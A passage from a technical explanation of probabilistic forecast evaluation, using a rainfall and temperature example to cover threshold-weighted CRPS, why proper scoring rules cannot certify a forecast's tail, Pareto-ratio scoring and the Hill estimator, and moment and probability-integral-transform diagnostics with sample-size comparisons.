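The true forecast also looks badly biased on the extreme days, because its mean is 5 and the readings average 25. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome creates such a bias even when the forecasts are calibrated. The editor can avoid it by choosing days using information available beforehand, such as whether a storm warning was in force.

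An editor who cares mainly about heavy rain can use the threshold-weighted CRPS. It scores every day, but integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution function and the step function only over thresholds above a chosen level. To compute it, the editor can raise every draw and reading below that level to the level itself, then calculate the ordinary CRPS. With a level of 20 millimetres, the true forecast has an expected loss of 0.09 and the alarmist 0.58. The loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores how a forecast distributes probability below 20 millimetres.

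### Why no proper loss can certify a tail

Even scoring every day with a strictly proper loss does not show that a forecast's tail is right. Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved in 2019 that, under weak conditions, forecasts with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected loss as close as we like to that of the true distribution.

A short argument shows why. Let Q be the true distribution and H one with a much heavier tail, and let the forecast F follow Q with probability 1 − ε and H with probability ε. If F were the truth, properness would give L(F, F) ≤ L(Q, F). Both sides are averages over Q and H, so

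(1 − ε)L(F, Q) + εL(F, H) ≤ (1 − ε)L(Q, Q) + εL(Q, H).

Rearranging, and using L(F, H) ≥ L(H, H), gives

L(F, Q) − L(Q, Q) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) × [L(Q, H) − L(H, H)].

The left side is the loss gap of F. If the bracket is finite, the gap goes to zero as ε does, but F has the far tail of H for every positive ε.

For instance, let Q be exponential with mean 5, and let H exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x/5)². With ε = 0.001, the forecast overstates the probability of a day with more than 100 millimetres by a factor of about 1,100. Its CRPS gap is only 0.00000013 millimetres, and the expected difference takes about 120 million days to reach two standard errors.

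Using several losses does not help. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) reports a proof by Sam Allen and colleagues that even the largest gap over many losses can stay small. The paper instead proposes dividing each of the k largest outcomes by the (k+1)th largest and scoring the ratios against a power-law distribution. If the true tail follows a power law, the ratios approach a Pareto distribution, in which a ratio exceeds v with probability v^(−1/γ) for v ≥ 1. The tail index γ measures how heavy the tail is.

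Under the log loss, the average loss of a stated γ is

log γ + (1/γ + 1) × (average of log v),

which is lowest when γ equals the average of log v. This is the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of the tail index. The method depends on the choice of k. It also assumes a power-law tail, so it does not apply to exponential rainfall.

Moments constrain tails, as the Lindsay-Basak bound shows, but only if the true distribution's moments match the forecast's. Here they don't match, because H has infinite variance and Q does not. If the roles were reversed, with F the truth and Q the forecast, the editor could not check from the outcomes whether the moments match. Readings from H would turn up on one day in a thousand on average, and a year would contain none with probability 69%.

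### Moments as diagnostics

Checking a moment can reveal a specific fault in fewer days than comparing losses, if the editor knows which moment to check. The two-peaked temperature distribution and its normal rival have the same first three moments, but their fourth moments are 2.18 and 3. The table shows how many independent days each method needs to detect the rival's error. After the number of days in the "two standard errors" column, the observed difference has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. An 80% chance requires twice as many days.

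| Method | Expected difference | Daily standard deviation | Two standard errors | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired log loss | 0.038 | 0.26 | 180 | 370 |
| Paired CRPS | 0.0029 | 0.027 | 340 | 680 |
| Average of y⁴ against 3 | 0.82 | 4.85 | 140 | 280 |
| Average of y⁴ − 6y² + 3 against 0 | 0.82 | 3.05 | 55 | 110 |

The check in the last row is faster because much of the noise in y⁴ comes from days when y² is also large, and subtracting 6y² removes that noise. But these checks show only that the normal forecast is wrong, while the paired losses compare it with a particular alternative. An editor who checked only the mean, variance and third moment would never have found the error.

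Raw moments are awkward when the forecast changes every day or has heavy tails. The econometric check mentioned earlier avoids both problems by using the probability integral transform, u = F(y), for each day. If the forecasts are right and continuous, these values are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the forecasts were, so the editor can pool them. Their kth moment should be 1/(k + 1). Because the values are bounded, all their moments exist, even for Cauchy forecasts, and together identify their distribution. In 2015 Malte Knüppel proposed tests of these moments that allow for dependence over time, for use with forecasts made several steps ahead.

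For the normal rival, the variance of u is 0.092 instead of 1/12, or 0.083, and the difference reaches two standard errors after about 235 days. The number of days needed again depends on the moment. With w = 2u − 1, which should be uniform between −1 and 1, the average of w⁴ takes about 1,100 days to differ from its expected value by two standard errors, while the average of the fourth Legendre polynomial, (35w⁴ − 30w² + 3)/8, takes about 70.

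Passing all of these tests does not show that each day's forecast is right. Tsyplakov's unfocused forecaster would pass them because its values of u are uniform.
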